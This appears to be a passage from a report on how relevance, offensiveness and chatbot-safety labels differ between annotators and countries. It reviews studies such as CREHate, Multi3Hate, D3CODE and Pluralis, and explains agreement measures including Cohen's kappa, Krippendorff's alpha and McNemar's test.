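Google has more specific rules for English pages in locales that use another language. It tells annotators to assume that people who search in the language of the locale want results in that language. If most people there cannot read English, annotators should treat an English page as useless unless the query asks for one. This applies even to some queries in Latin letters. A Hindi speaker who types "ronaldo" probably wants a Hindi page about the footballer, and a Korean who types "samsung tablet" probably wants Samsung's Korean site. But somebody who searches in Hindi for Harvard's website wants the English site, because that is the official one.

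These rules correct for an obvious bias in who the annotators are. "We know that you can read English," Google tells them, "(you are reading this document!)". Annotators must read English to follow an English guideline, but not all the people they represent can. The annotators in NeuCLIR, a TREC track on searching across languages, also work from English-language instructions. People who read English may also differ from their neighbours in education, income and favourite websites, and a rule about the language of a page doesn't correct for those differences.

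Google treats Singapore as an exception. The country has four official languages, but English is dominant, so an English Wikipedia page about Barack Obama is very helpful for the locale English (SG). This case is easy because the query, page and locale are all in English. A Tamil query from Singapore would be harder, since many people there read both languages. For places where English is widely spoken, Google advises only that English sites "could be helpful, depending on the query". Google also lets annotators whose task language is English skip this part of the guideline, so those working on English (SG) may never see the example.

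### Annotators disagree, but system rankings mostly hold

Even when given a locale and a stated need, two careful people often grade the same document differently. Ellen Voorhees tested how much this matters in a study first published in 1998. She used TREC collections in which one annotator had labelled all the documents for a query and two more had relabelled a sample as relevant or not relevant. Their agreement was only about 0.4, where 1 is complete agreement. But when she ranked search systems using different annotators' labels, the rankings were very similar.

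She measured similarity with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Parry and colleagues give her result as 0.89, which means that about 94 or 95 of every 100 pairs of systems were in the same order whichever labels she used.

They repeated the study on a 2019 TREC collection with 43 queries from the search engine Bing. This collection had short passages as documents, no narratives, and a four-grade scale. Eight academics who study search did the new labelling, two per query. Their agreement with the original annotators was very low on four grades, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.17 and 0.28 depending on the pair. It rose to between 0.31 and 0.44 when the researchers merged the grades into two. The system rankings were still similar, with an average tau of 0.88 to 0.90.

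Much of the disagreement came from annotators guessing what the searcher needed. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about a speech disorder, one annotator imagined somebody worried about a brother or sister. The other rejected nearly everything, having imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between the two conditions. Two annotators also disagreed on "is cdg airport in main paris", even though both thought it was about the distance from the city. They differed mainly on how to grade pages that only partly answered the question. A narrative would probably have helped more with the first query than the second.

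The annotation setting may also matter. The two new annotators for a query agreed with each other somewhat more than with the original annotator. They were also stricter overall, often giving a grade one step lower. This reduced most systems' scores but largely preserved their ranking. Strict annotators might therefore do no harm when a company compares two systems within one country. But if it compares average grades in Japan and Brazil, it could mistake stricter annotators for worse search results.

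The order was less stable for systems based on large language models or trained on their output. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same collection may have fitted some systems to the original annotators' opinions. If so, systems developed against a collection labelled in one country could gradually come to interpret queries as annotators there do.

### Why a shared error may not cancel out

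Disagreement has little effect on rankings when the errors are roughly random, because they largely cancel over many queries. Errors shared by a whole region may not cancel, and a simple calculation shows how they can reverse a ranking.

Suppose a company is choosing between two search systems for Hindi speakers. System A favours Hindi pages and system B favours English ones. Searchers would, on average, grade A's results 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale. Random errors add noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to the measured difference on each query. Over *n* independent queries, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 points for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000. With enough queries, the company will see that A is better.

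Now suppose that the annotators all read English well, forget that many searchers don't, and overrate B's results by an average of 0.3 points. The company should then expect to measure:

> A's measured lead = true lead − shared error in B's favour = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2

B will appear to be 0.2 points better no matter how many queries the company adds. If both systems returned the same number of English pages, the error would raise both scores by about the same amount and A would still win. A shared error reverses the ranking only when it favours the worse system by more than the true gap between them.

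That gap can be small in practice. Google combines its grades into a single score from 0 to 100, and its former search executive Pandu Nayak testified in court that losing Wikipedia would lower the score by only about half a point, according to Rijo. A shared error of the same size could therefore hide a very serious loss. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi and Mackenzie, 2026) also cites earlier research in which systematic annotator errors changed system rankings even though the labels mostly agreed.

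### How much people disagree within one institution

Before a company attributes disagreement between two countries to culture, it needs to know how much people within one country disagree. The *NORMASTCU* collection (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline. Four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts labelled search results from the court's own rules and regulations as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. They received their guideline orally at a single meeting and decided for themselves what each query meant.

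The auditors labelled 812 pairs of queries and documents, though not every auditor labelled every pair. On 54% of the pairs, all the labels matched. On 28%, the labels differed by one grade. On 18%, at least one auditor chose "relevant" and another chose "irrelevant".

The 18% figure understates the disagreement because it includes 360 pairs that everybody considered irrelevant. Among the other 452 pairs, 33% received opposite labels. The people who labelled them had the same nationality, employer and profession, and had all helped to curate the documents.

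One query was "regimento interno", meaning rules of procedure. Both the court and its training institute have such rules, and later acts have amended both sets. One auditor might accept all of these documents, another might want only the main text, and a third might reject everything about the institute. If the fourth auditor had been Portuguese, a reader might have wrongly attributed such disagreement to nationality rather than to the ambiguous query.

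The auditors also varied in strictness. One marked 26% of documents as relevant and another only 15%. Fernandes and colleagues then ranked 15 search systems using each auditor's labels alone, and compared each ranking with one based on the four auditors' average grades. When the systems were scored on a standard measure that rewards putting the most relevant documents first, tau was above 0.9 for two auditors but only 0.54 for the other two. By Voorhees's rule of thumb, rankings with a tau below 0.8 are noticeably different.

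This seems to count against her finding, although part of the difference may arise because the two auditors with low values each skipped around 90 to 100 pairs. Eight of the 15 systems were also variants of the same method, so small changes in the labels could easily change their order. The result is stronger evidence against relying on one annotator with incomplete labels than against system rankings in general.

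The 18% baseline does not transfer directly to other projects, because vaguer queries or a longer scale would change it. A company comparing Brazil with Portugal should have several people in each country label the same pairs, then check whether labellers disagree more between countries than within them.

### Language models as relevance judges

Fernandes and colleagues also had three language models label the same pairs. On average, all three gave higher scores than the auditors, by between 0.08 and 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Sabiazinho-4 specialises in Brazilian Portuguese, yet it scored the pairs considerably higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no such specialisation. Specialising in the local language was evidently not enough to bring the model's scores into line with the auditors'.

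The models' lenient judgements changed the system rankings fairly little under the score that rewards good ordering, where tau ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. Tau was somewhat lower, between 0.79 and 0.87, when the researchers counted only how many of the top ten results were relevant. That count depends on a yes-or-no cutoff, so lenient judgements can change it by moving documents over the cutoff.

Developers can also tell a judge whose point of view to take. Mohtadi and Mackenzie tested this with six models and two TREC collections. They added "You are acting as" and a persona description to a standard prompt for grading relevance. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one persona was a single parent campaigning for education reform. Another was a nightclub interior designer, chosen because the role was unrelated to the query. Other personas included an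 evidence checker and a professional search rater.

For most of the larger models, the personas made the labels a little stricter or more lenient but rarely reversed them. The system rankings were also stable. On one collection, Llama 3.1 70B's rankings with personas had a tau between 0.91 and 0.95 with the ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.93 without a persona. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, tau fell from 0.90 without a persona to 0.63 with the evidence checker persona. Even with larger models, the order of the best few systems sometimes changed while the overall ranking stayed stable, which matters to a company choosing between two strong candidates. All six models date from 2024, so current judges may be steadier.

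The experiment gives little guidance on locale. The researchers wanted to vary how the judge approached the task, so they left cultural and demographic details out of the personas. One of their two sources of personas was also a collection of American profiles. A model told to act as a searcher in Melbourne might recognise that "football" probably means Australian rules, because this is widely documented. It is less clear whether the model would also match Melburnians' judgements on less famous differences. Mohtadi and Mackenzie cite research in which personas did not reliably reproduce the variety of real annotators' labels.

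### Comparisons between countries

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same queries and documents to annotators in several countries and comparing their relevance labels. A brief search found no such study. Some may well exist, for example in research on crowdworkers or shopping searches, and search companies may have unpublished results.

The closest evidence here is a remark from Parry and colleagues' pilot that annotators from outside the United States generally found American topics difficult. One puzzling query was "dog day afternoon meaning", which could refer to the phrase or to the film *Dog Day Afternoon*. These comments were about difficulty and do not show that the annotators' labels differed by country.

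Voorhees's finding therefore offers only limited reassurance to a company that works across regions. It shows that rankings can stay stable when individuals disagree a lot, but not that they would stay stable if everyone in a region made the same error. The risk probably varies a great deal by query. "Pictures of kittens" should get much the same grades everywhere, while "football" and "minimum wage rate" will not, so a company with a small budget should start by checking queries whose meaning or answer depends on where the searcher is.

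## Offensiveness, safety and appropriateness labels compared across countries

Researchers have asked people in several countries to label the same items for offensiveness, which they have not done for search results. The labels always differ between countries, but the headline figures often overstate the difference, and it is hard to tell how much of it is cultural.

### The same English posts in five countries

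In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing, mostly American dataset and collected the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 each for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. To find these 600, they searched for groups that local people had named as common targets of hate. Five annotators in each of these countries and five in the United States labelled each post as hate or not, and the majority in each country decided that country's label.

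All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. One country differed from the other four on another 25.5%. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

Any two groups as small as five people will disagree about some posts, so the researchers pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two random groups of five, and compared their majorities. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average. The average pair of countries agreed only about two percentage points less often. This gap is about 2.6 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than a reader might expect from the 56.2% figure.

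The comparison may understate the effect of nationality. Two random groups will sometimes disagree because one happens to contain more Singaporeans. Two groups from the same country would be a better baseline, but that would take ten annotators per country.

Disagreement within Singapore and South Africa probably also explains some of the low agreement between them. Annotators in these two countries had the lowest internal agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa) of 0.34 and 0.35, compared with 0.46 in the United States. When five people are closely split, one changed vote can reverse the majority, so these countries' labels would probably match any other country's less often.

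Differences in recruitment also complicate the comparison. Lee and colleagues found their Australian, British and South African annotators on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, the Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the Singaporeans on the platform Tictag. Where Singapore's labels stand out, the cause could therefore be the country or the platform. But the platform can't explain everything, because the British and American annotators came from different sites and still agreed slightly more often than the random groups. The annotators also differed in age, with only 3% of the Americans in their twenties, compared with 73% of the South Africans.

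The researchers also report that countries further apart on an index of cultural distance agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.66 across ten pairs of countries. But this result depends heavily on Singapore, which the index places far from the other four. South Africa is the closest of the four to Singapore, yet these two countries agreed least.

The guideline may also have affected the differences between countries. It defined hate speech as an attack on people for characteristics such as race or religion, which sounds prescriptive. But it also instructed annotators to label "based on your cultural perspectives" and to consider how people of their nationality would see the post. An annotator in Cape Town who thought a joke was harmless might mark it as hate because she expected other South Africans to object. If people exaggerate what is typical of their own country, this instruction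 would make opinions look more different across countries than they are.

To find out why labels differed between countries, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts. They most often attributed the differences to sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics. They inferred these reasons from the posts, without asking the annotators.

### Memes in five languages

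CREHate's annotators all read English text. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) let annotators work in their own language. The researchers translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled every meme.

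Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of memes on average, compared with 79% for random groups. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%), and the United States and India least often (67%). Chinese annotators labelled 63% of the memes as hate speech, Indians 60% and Americans 51%.

A rough check on these figures suggests that Indian annotators were not simply stricter than American ones. If they had been, they would have flagged every meme the Americans flagged plus another 9%, and the two countries would have disagreed only on that 9%. They actually disagreed on 33%, which means Indians alone flagged about 21% of the memes and Americans alone about 12%. Some of this disagreement is noise, since random groups also disagreed on about a fifth of the memes, but a stricter Indian threshold cannot explain the memes that only Americans flagged.

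Some disagreements came from local knowledge. Only the German annotators labelled a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" as hate speech, presumably because they remembered the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 and the dispute over refugees that followed. In other cases, attitudes probably mattered more. American and Chinese annotators agreed on only 42% of memes about transgender people, though this was one of 15 topics, so the figure is probably based on about 20 memes.

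Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between those countries. Of their explanations, 85% fell under themes that probably reflect culture, such as social norms and sensitivity about minorities, and only 5% under language errors. This is evidence that translation was not the main problem. But the seven knew they were explaining a disagreement between two countries, which may have encouraged them to look for cultural reasons.

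Countries differed from random groups by five percentage points in this study and by two in CREHate. Language may explain the larger gap, but so may the different countries and kinds of content used in the two studies.

### Eight regions and a definition of "extremely offensive"

For a much larger study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each participant rated 35 English comments from a set of 4,554, drawn from datasets published by Jigsaw, a Google unit. The five-point scale ran from "not offensive at all", scored as 0, to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated every comment.

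Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), both at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The three that did not were North America with Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa with the "Indian cultural sphere" (India and Singapore), and Oceania with the Sinosphere.

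With so many ratings, even small differences can be statistically significant. The largest gap between regions was 0.39 points, while the standard deviation within the highest and lowest regions was about 1.2 to 1.5, so many people in Oceania gave higher ratings than many people in the Arab countries.

Oceania and the Sinosphere had identical averages but still disagreed about individual comments. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same data, lists three of the comments that divided the regions most. One complained about transgender athletes, and another attacked Donald Trump's supporters and a Christian they were defending. The majority in Oceania found both offensive, and the majority in the Sinosphere found neither offensive. These examples are weak evidence, because the researchers picked them out of thousands and a regional majority could rest on three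 people.

The study tested whether giving participants a definition reduces regional differences. Half of them received a note defining "extremely offensive" as profanity or very rude language that uses "fighting or hurtful words" to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of offensiveness. The researchers measured regional differences with an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation expected by chance. A value near 1 would mean no sign of a regional difference. F was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it.

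The differences therefore shrank somewhat but remained significant. F also depends on how noisy the ratings are, so the drop of about a fifth in F does not mean the gaps between regions shrank by a fifth.

The definition was also a weak intervention. It described only the top of the scale, while the average rating was near the bottom, so it gave no help to a participant choosing between the two lowest ratings for a mildly sarcastic comment. It also relied on words such as "rude" and "impolite", which people in different countries may understand differently. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, only detailed rules raised agreement. The regional test is therefore good evidence against relying on a short definition, but weak evidence about what a detailed guideline could achieve.

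Two other choices affected the size of the differences. Half of the comments were ones on which Jigsaw's annotators had tended to disagree, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Ordinary comments would probably divide regions less. The researchers also chose five control comments that they all agreed were harmless, such as "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on," and excluded anyone who found any of them offensive. This removed careless participants, but it may also have removed people who are unusually easy to offend, who may be more common in some regions than in others.

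### People differ more than countries

Davani and colleagues also estimated that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Most of the rest presumably came from the comments themselves and from noise.

Knowing that an annotator is Brazilian is therefore little help in predicting how she will rate a comment, and knowing only that she is Latin American helps even less. A company that groups countries into regions may hide most of the national differences it wants to find.

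The 2.9% can still matter to a company that compares countries' average ratings. If it averages the ratings of *n* people in a country, the individual part shrinks to 39.5/*n*, while the country part stays at 2.9. The individual part is about 13 with three annotators, 2.8 with 14, and 0.4 with 100. With 100 annotators per country, the company may therefore clearly see a gap between two countries that it would miss with three.

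After rating the comments, participants answered a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these, care (sparing other people harm) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination), statistically explained part of the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, and those who scored one point above it on purity gave ratings 0.05 points higher. A country's average score on either concern did not significantly predict its ratings.

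This suggests that moral values matter mainly as differences between individuals, who may live in the same place. But the evidence is correlational. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, so they would score high on care and rate comments as more offensive even if the two were unrelated.

The Chinese results are doubtful. Participants in China gave an average rating below 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. The researchers suspected that their Chinese sample of 176 people was unusual, partly because two thirds were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country. The regional differences remained when they excluded China.

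Another conclusion, a general claim about Western countries, did depend on the participants from China, who made up about 4% of the total. The researchers tested whether people in countries culturally similar to the United States found comments less offensive. The relationship was not significant with China included (p = 0.18) but was significant without it (p = 0.005).

### Which harms people consider worst

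Average ratings can differ between countries simply because raters in one country are stricter. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) largely avoids this problem by comparing which harms people consider worse than others. The survey covered 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person judged a random 33 of 66 types of harmful content, which ranged from clickbait to terrorism.

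For each type, participants read an example, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. They said how large a fine the poster deserved and how much Facebook should spend on removing the post immediately. People differ widely in what they consider a large fine, so the researchers rescaled each participant's answers to the same minimum and maximum.

The countries' rankings of the harms were broadly similar, though no two were identical. Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Brazil and the United States also had similar rankings, and both placed marijuana sales relatively low, while Vietnam and Indonesia placed them high.

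For 18 of the 66 types, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart. The gap was 45 places for depictions of self-injury and for the sexualisation of minors, and one place for clickbait, which every country ranked last or second to last.

Jiang and colleagues found that countries agreed most about the mildest and most severe harms. This is partly inevitable, because a harm can only come first or last overall if most countries rank it near that end. Some of the large differences between countries over harms in the middle may also be noise. Each type of harm received only about 100 ratings per country, and many types had similar severity scores, so a small error could move a harm many places in a country's ranking.

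The survey was in each country's main language, so a few gaps may come from translation. Its questions were also about types of content rather than real posts. People in two countries might agree that harassment is serious and still disagree about whether a particular joke is harassment.

### Whose labels existing datasets and models match

These differences matter to a company that buys a ready-made classifier, because the classifier's labels may fit some countries better than others. Davani and colleagues compared their participants' majority ratings with the original Jigsaw labels and with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments. The Jigsaw labels correlated weakly with the ratings from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe. Perspective's scores best matched the ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries. Both the labels and the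 scores matched the ratings from Oceania and the Sinosphere worst.

Although Perspective is an American tool, it doesn't match American opinion best. The researchers suggest this is because dataset creators hire many crowdworkers in poorer countries. They also give a simpler possible reason, that Jigsaw's labels and Perspective's scores tend to be high, and so do the ratings in the regions that matched Perspective best. Both the labels and the scores measure toxicity, which Jigsaw defines by whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, and a comment can be offensive without doing that.

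Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6% of the CREHate posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hate "in Singapore" did not improve its match with the Singaporean labels. Bui and colleagues tested five models that can read images, varying the language and form of input. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the models' labels were closest to the American ones.

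The American annotators had also flagged the fewest memes, so a model that rarely labels anything hate speech could match them best for that reason alone. All these models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. A company could check a current model by having people in each country label a sample of the company's own content and comparing how closely the model matches each country's labels.

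### Safety and appropriateness of chatbot answers

The studies above examine people's posts rather than chatbots' answers. In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar asked three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to relabel 1,095 short chatbot exchanges. Under the original labels, which the researchers attribute to Western annotators, 501 answers were unsafe, compared with 959 under the new labels.

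This near-doubling may be misleading because the two sets of labels are hard to compare. Classifiers had produced the original labels for two of the five categories, which contain about half the exchanges, and people had checked only 200 samples. Ajayi and colleagues also counted a three-to-three tie as unsafe.

The gap remains when the two machine-labelled categories are left out. In the other three, the share of unsafe labels rose from 49% (263 of 542) to 95% (513 of 542). The tie rule affects these figures too, but it would have to account for 250 answers to explain the whole increase.

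The volunteers' written reasons suggest that they understood the criterion differently from the original annotators. The guideline counted agreement with a toxic message as unsafe. When a user swore and the chatbot politely ignored it, many volunteers treated this as agreement. The researchers suggest that cultures differ in how much they approve of confronting bad behaviour. The volunteers' individual training or the new requirement to give reasons could also have made them stricter. With three people per country, it is impossible to tell whether culture was the cause, especially as the three Nigerians agreed with each other little better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19).

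To distinguish danger from bad manners, *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, July 2026) asked annotators about safety and appropriateness in separate questions. It defined an answer as unsafe if it encourages harm, danger or a crime under local law, and as inappropriate if it violates local manners, beliefs or taboos.

Pluralis contains 6,448 prompts for Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, in English and local languages. Each combines a short text with a picture and is meant to be sensitive only when the two appear together. One pairs the text "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral, so a chatbot that recommends the gift gives a safe but inappropriate answer. A chatbot that encourages somebody to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore gives an unsafe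 answer, because importing e-cigarettes is illegal there.

The two questions still overlap. The annotators also rated each problem's severity from 1 to 5, and the top of the appropriateness scale includes breaking strict local laws. In one worked example, written for an automated judge, an answer that recommends a pit bull as a pet in Taiwan receives a 5 on both scales. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot breaks the law or merely embarrasses people would do better to keep illegality out of the appropriateness scale.

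Three annotators judged each answer. The table gives their agreement within each locale, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Locale | Annotators | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Three volunteers | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Singapore | 15 people hired through a vendor | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Korea, English prompts | Nine people hired through a vendor | Above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | Nine co-authors of the paper | About 0.5 |
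| India | 12 people hired through a vendor | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Pakistan | Three volunteers, including a co-author | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Taiwan | Volunteers | 0.35 to 0.65 |

The annotators in Korea changed along with the prompt language, so the striking contrast there is not clear evidence that Korean-language prompts expose cultural disagreements that English hides. Vendor staff may have followed the written standards more carefully, or been keener to give the expected answer. The co-authors, who were mostly graduate students and had a median age of 27, may have felt freer to disagree.

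The chatbots' answers also differed. An automated check found 18% of the answers to Korean-language prompts ungrammatical, compared with 2% of those to Korea's English prompts. Ungrammatical answers are harder to judge. If both groups of annotators had labelled some answers in both languages, Parrish and colleagues could have separated the effect of the annotators from that of the language.

Annotators who agree with each other may still not represent their country. The Singapore group had nine Malay-language and six Tamil-language annotators but no Chinese group, although most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese. A Tamil annotator may well know about the clock taboo, but she has to predict how Chinese Singaporeans would react.

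These figures also can't show whether two countries would label the same answer differently, because each team wrote prompts for its own locale and less than 1% of the combinations of text and picture appear in more than one. One exception is "Should I take my pregnant wife to a graveyard?", which is in both the Pakistani and Bangladeshi sets. Prompts like this could serve as bridge items, which annotators in every region label so that a company can compare the results.

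### What these designs cannot separate

India appears in five of these six studies, each time as a different group of people:

- Davani and colleagues surveyed Indians who described their English as very good.
- Jiang and colleagues surveyed Facebook users in Hindi.
- Bui and colleagues recruited native Hindi speakers on Prolific, and accepted some who lived abroad when they ran short.
- Ajayi and colleagues relied on three volunteers.
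- Parrish and colleagues used 12 vendor staff, divided between English, Hindi and Tamil.

Any of these groups might differ from Americans, but none is a representative sample of India. A difference between "Indian" and "American" labels may partly be a difference between graduates and other people, or between experienced crowdworkers and first-time volunteers.

Studies that compare countries can have everyone label in one language or let people use their own, and either choice can distort the comparison. If everyone labels in English, the items stay the same, but in Egypt or Vietnam only fluent English speakers can take part, and they may be richer or better educated than most people there. More people can take part when the items are translated, but a translation may be ruder or milder than the original.

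Fluency is also hard to check. In D3CODE, participants could say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Vietnamese participants probably did not understand American comments better than Americans did. Perhaps people selected for their good English were reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead. If so, their guesses would appear in the data as regional opinions. Researchers could study this by randomly assigning bilingual annotators to the English or the translated version and asking some of them to explain what the comment means.

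The studies also used different guidelines. Depending on the study, annotators predicted their compatriots' views, gave their own, set fines, or applied written standards to local law, so a larger gap in one study than another may reflect the task. Only the test of the "extremely offensive" definition changed the guideline while keeping the comments the same, and it changed just one sentence. None of the six studies randomly assigned annotators within each country to either a detailed prescriptive guideline or a vague one, so they can't show how far the messaging company's rewritten workplace rule would narrow the gap between its home country and the others.

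## Measuring disagreement within and between regions

The messaging company has to measure the gap between the two countries under both the old and new workplace rules to learn whether the rewrite narrows it. Comparing agreement scores, which most annotation projects already compute, isn't enough, because an agreement score combines every cause of disagreement, from carelessness to culture, and doesn't show whether one region is stricter than the other.

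### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label alike, can be high by chance. If two annotators each mark a random 95% of a chatbot's answers as safe without reading them, they will agree on about 90% of the answers (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

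> κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The numerator is therefore the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two annotators who labeled at random in this way would score about 0.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement makes it sensitive to rare labels. Suppose two regions label 100 answers and disagree about six of them, three in each direction. If both regions flag the same 47 answers as unsafe and neither flags another 47, kappa is 0.88. If both flag only 2 and neither flags 92, raw agreement is still 94%, but kappa falls to 0.37. Chance agreement is 50% in the first case and 90.5% in the second, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 50 percentage points in the first and 9.5 in the second. The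 six disagreements subtract 6 points in both cases, which is most of the 9.5.

Parry and colleagues' study of search results shows this effect. The two new annotators for one group of eight queries gave the same two-grade label to 89% of the passages, but their kappa was only 0.47.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low score in the second case is informative because the regions agreed on only two of the eight answers that either flagged, which matters a great deal if the purpose is to catch unsafe answers. Some statisticians still regard the paradox as a defect. James notes that some recent studies with very rare labels also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rarity. AC1 would be 0.93 in the second case, so a company that reported only AC1 would not reveal how much the regions disagreed about which answers to flag.

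### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

> α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if all the labels were randomly shuffled among the items. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the squared distance between two ratings instead, so a 1 and a 5 count as sixteen times the disagreement of a 1 and a 2.

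Cohen's kappa suits two annotators who have both labelled every item. Fleiss' kappa works with more annotators if every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits large projects in which each person sees only some of the items.

*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) also points out that Cohen's kappa lets the two annotators use a label at different rates, while alpha treats all annotators as interchangeable. Alpha's assumption is sensible for crowdworkers in one city, but between two regions it assumes away one of the differences the company is looking for.

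### Two cases with the same agreement

Suppose annotators in regions A and B label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, and each region's label for an answer is the one most of its annotators chose. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Both say unsafe | Only A says unsafe | Only B says unsafe | Neither | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 18 | 2 | 17 | 63 | 20 | 35 |
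| Case 2 | 18 | 9 | 10 | 63 | 27 | 28 |

Raw agreement is 81% in both cases. For kappa, the company first works out the chance agreement from each region's totals:

> Case 1: Pₑ = 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.59, so κ = (0.81 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.54
>
> Case 2: Pₑ = 0.27 × 0.28 + 0.73 × 0.72 = 0.60, so κ = (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.52

Alpha is 0.53 in both cases, because 55 of the 200 labels are "unsafe" each time and alpha takes no account of which region they came from. (James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with complete data, but the two are only close.)

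The company could not tell from any of these scores that region B flags 75% more answers than region A in case 1. Kappa is even slightly higher in that case. Two regions that use a label at different rates would agree less often by chance, so the same raw agreement produces a higher kappa.

A test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 does separate the cases. It uses only the 19 answers on which the regions disagree and checks whether the disagreements run equally in both directions. If *b* is the number of answers that only A flagged and *c* the number that only B flagged, the statistic is:

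> (b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic is (2 − 17)² / 19 = 11.8 in case 1 and (9 − 10)² / 19 = 0.05 in case 2. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, it would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and 11.8 less than one time in a thousand.

The company also needs to know the size of the difference. In case 1, region B's flagging rate is 15 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 23 points. In case 2, the difference is 1 point, but the interval runs from about 8 points in one direction to 10 in the other, so a hundred answers are too few to show that the regions are equally strict.

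Case 2 could also hide two differences that cancel out. Suppose the nine answers that only region A flagged all mention alcohol, and the ten that only region B flagged all criticise a religion. McNemar's statistic is then 9 for the answers about alcohol and 10 for the ones about religion, but 0.05 for all the answers together. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, produce the same cancellation with simulated labels from two groups who disagree about which of two comments is toxic. Each comment divides the groups cleanly, but when the researchers combine the comments, both groups look equally divided within themselves. A company can avoid this by testing each topic separately. It should choose the topics before looking at the labels, because anyone who searches 19 disagreements for a pattern will probably find one.

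### A strict region or a strict person

McNemar's test treats the answers as a sample and the annotators as fixed. A high value therefore shows that these particular annotators differ, possibly for reasons unrelated to where they live.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's agreement with them was very low (AC1 of 0.08 and 0.11), and the difference in marking rates explains much of this. Even if the newcomer had marked every item marked by the colleague with the 30.0% rate, the two would still have disagreed on 37% of the items, all of them marked as stigmatising only by the newcomer.

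These figures would have been the same if the newcomer had been the only annotator from another country. To tell whether a whole region is strict or only one annotator is, the company needs several annotators in each region and a measure that compares disagreement between regions with disagreement within them.

### Cross-replication reliability

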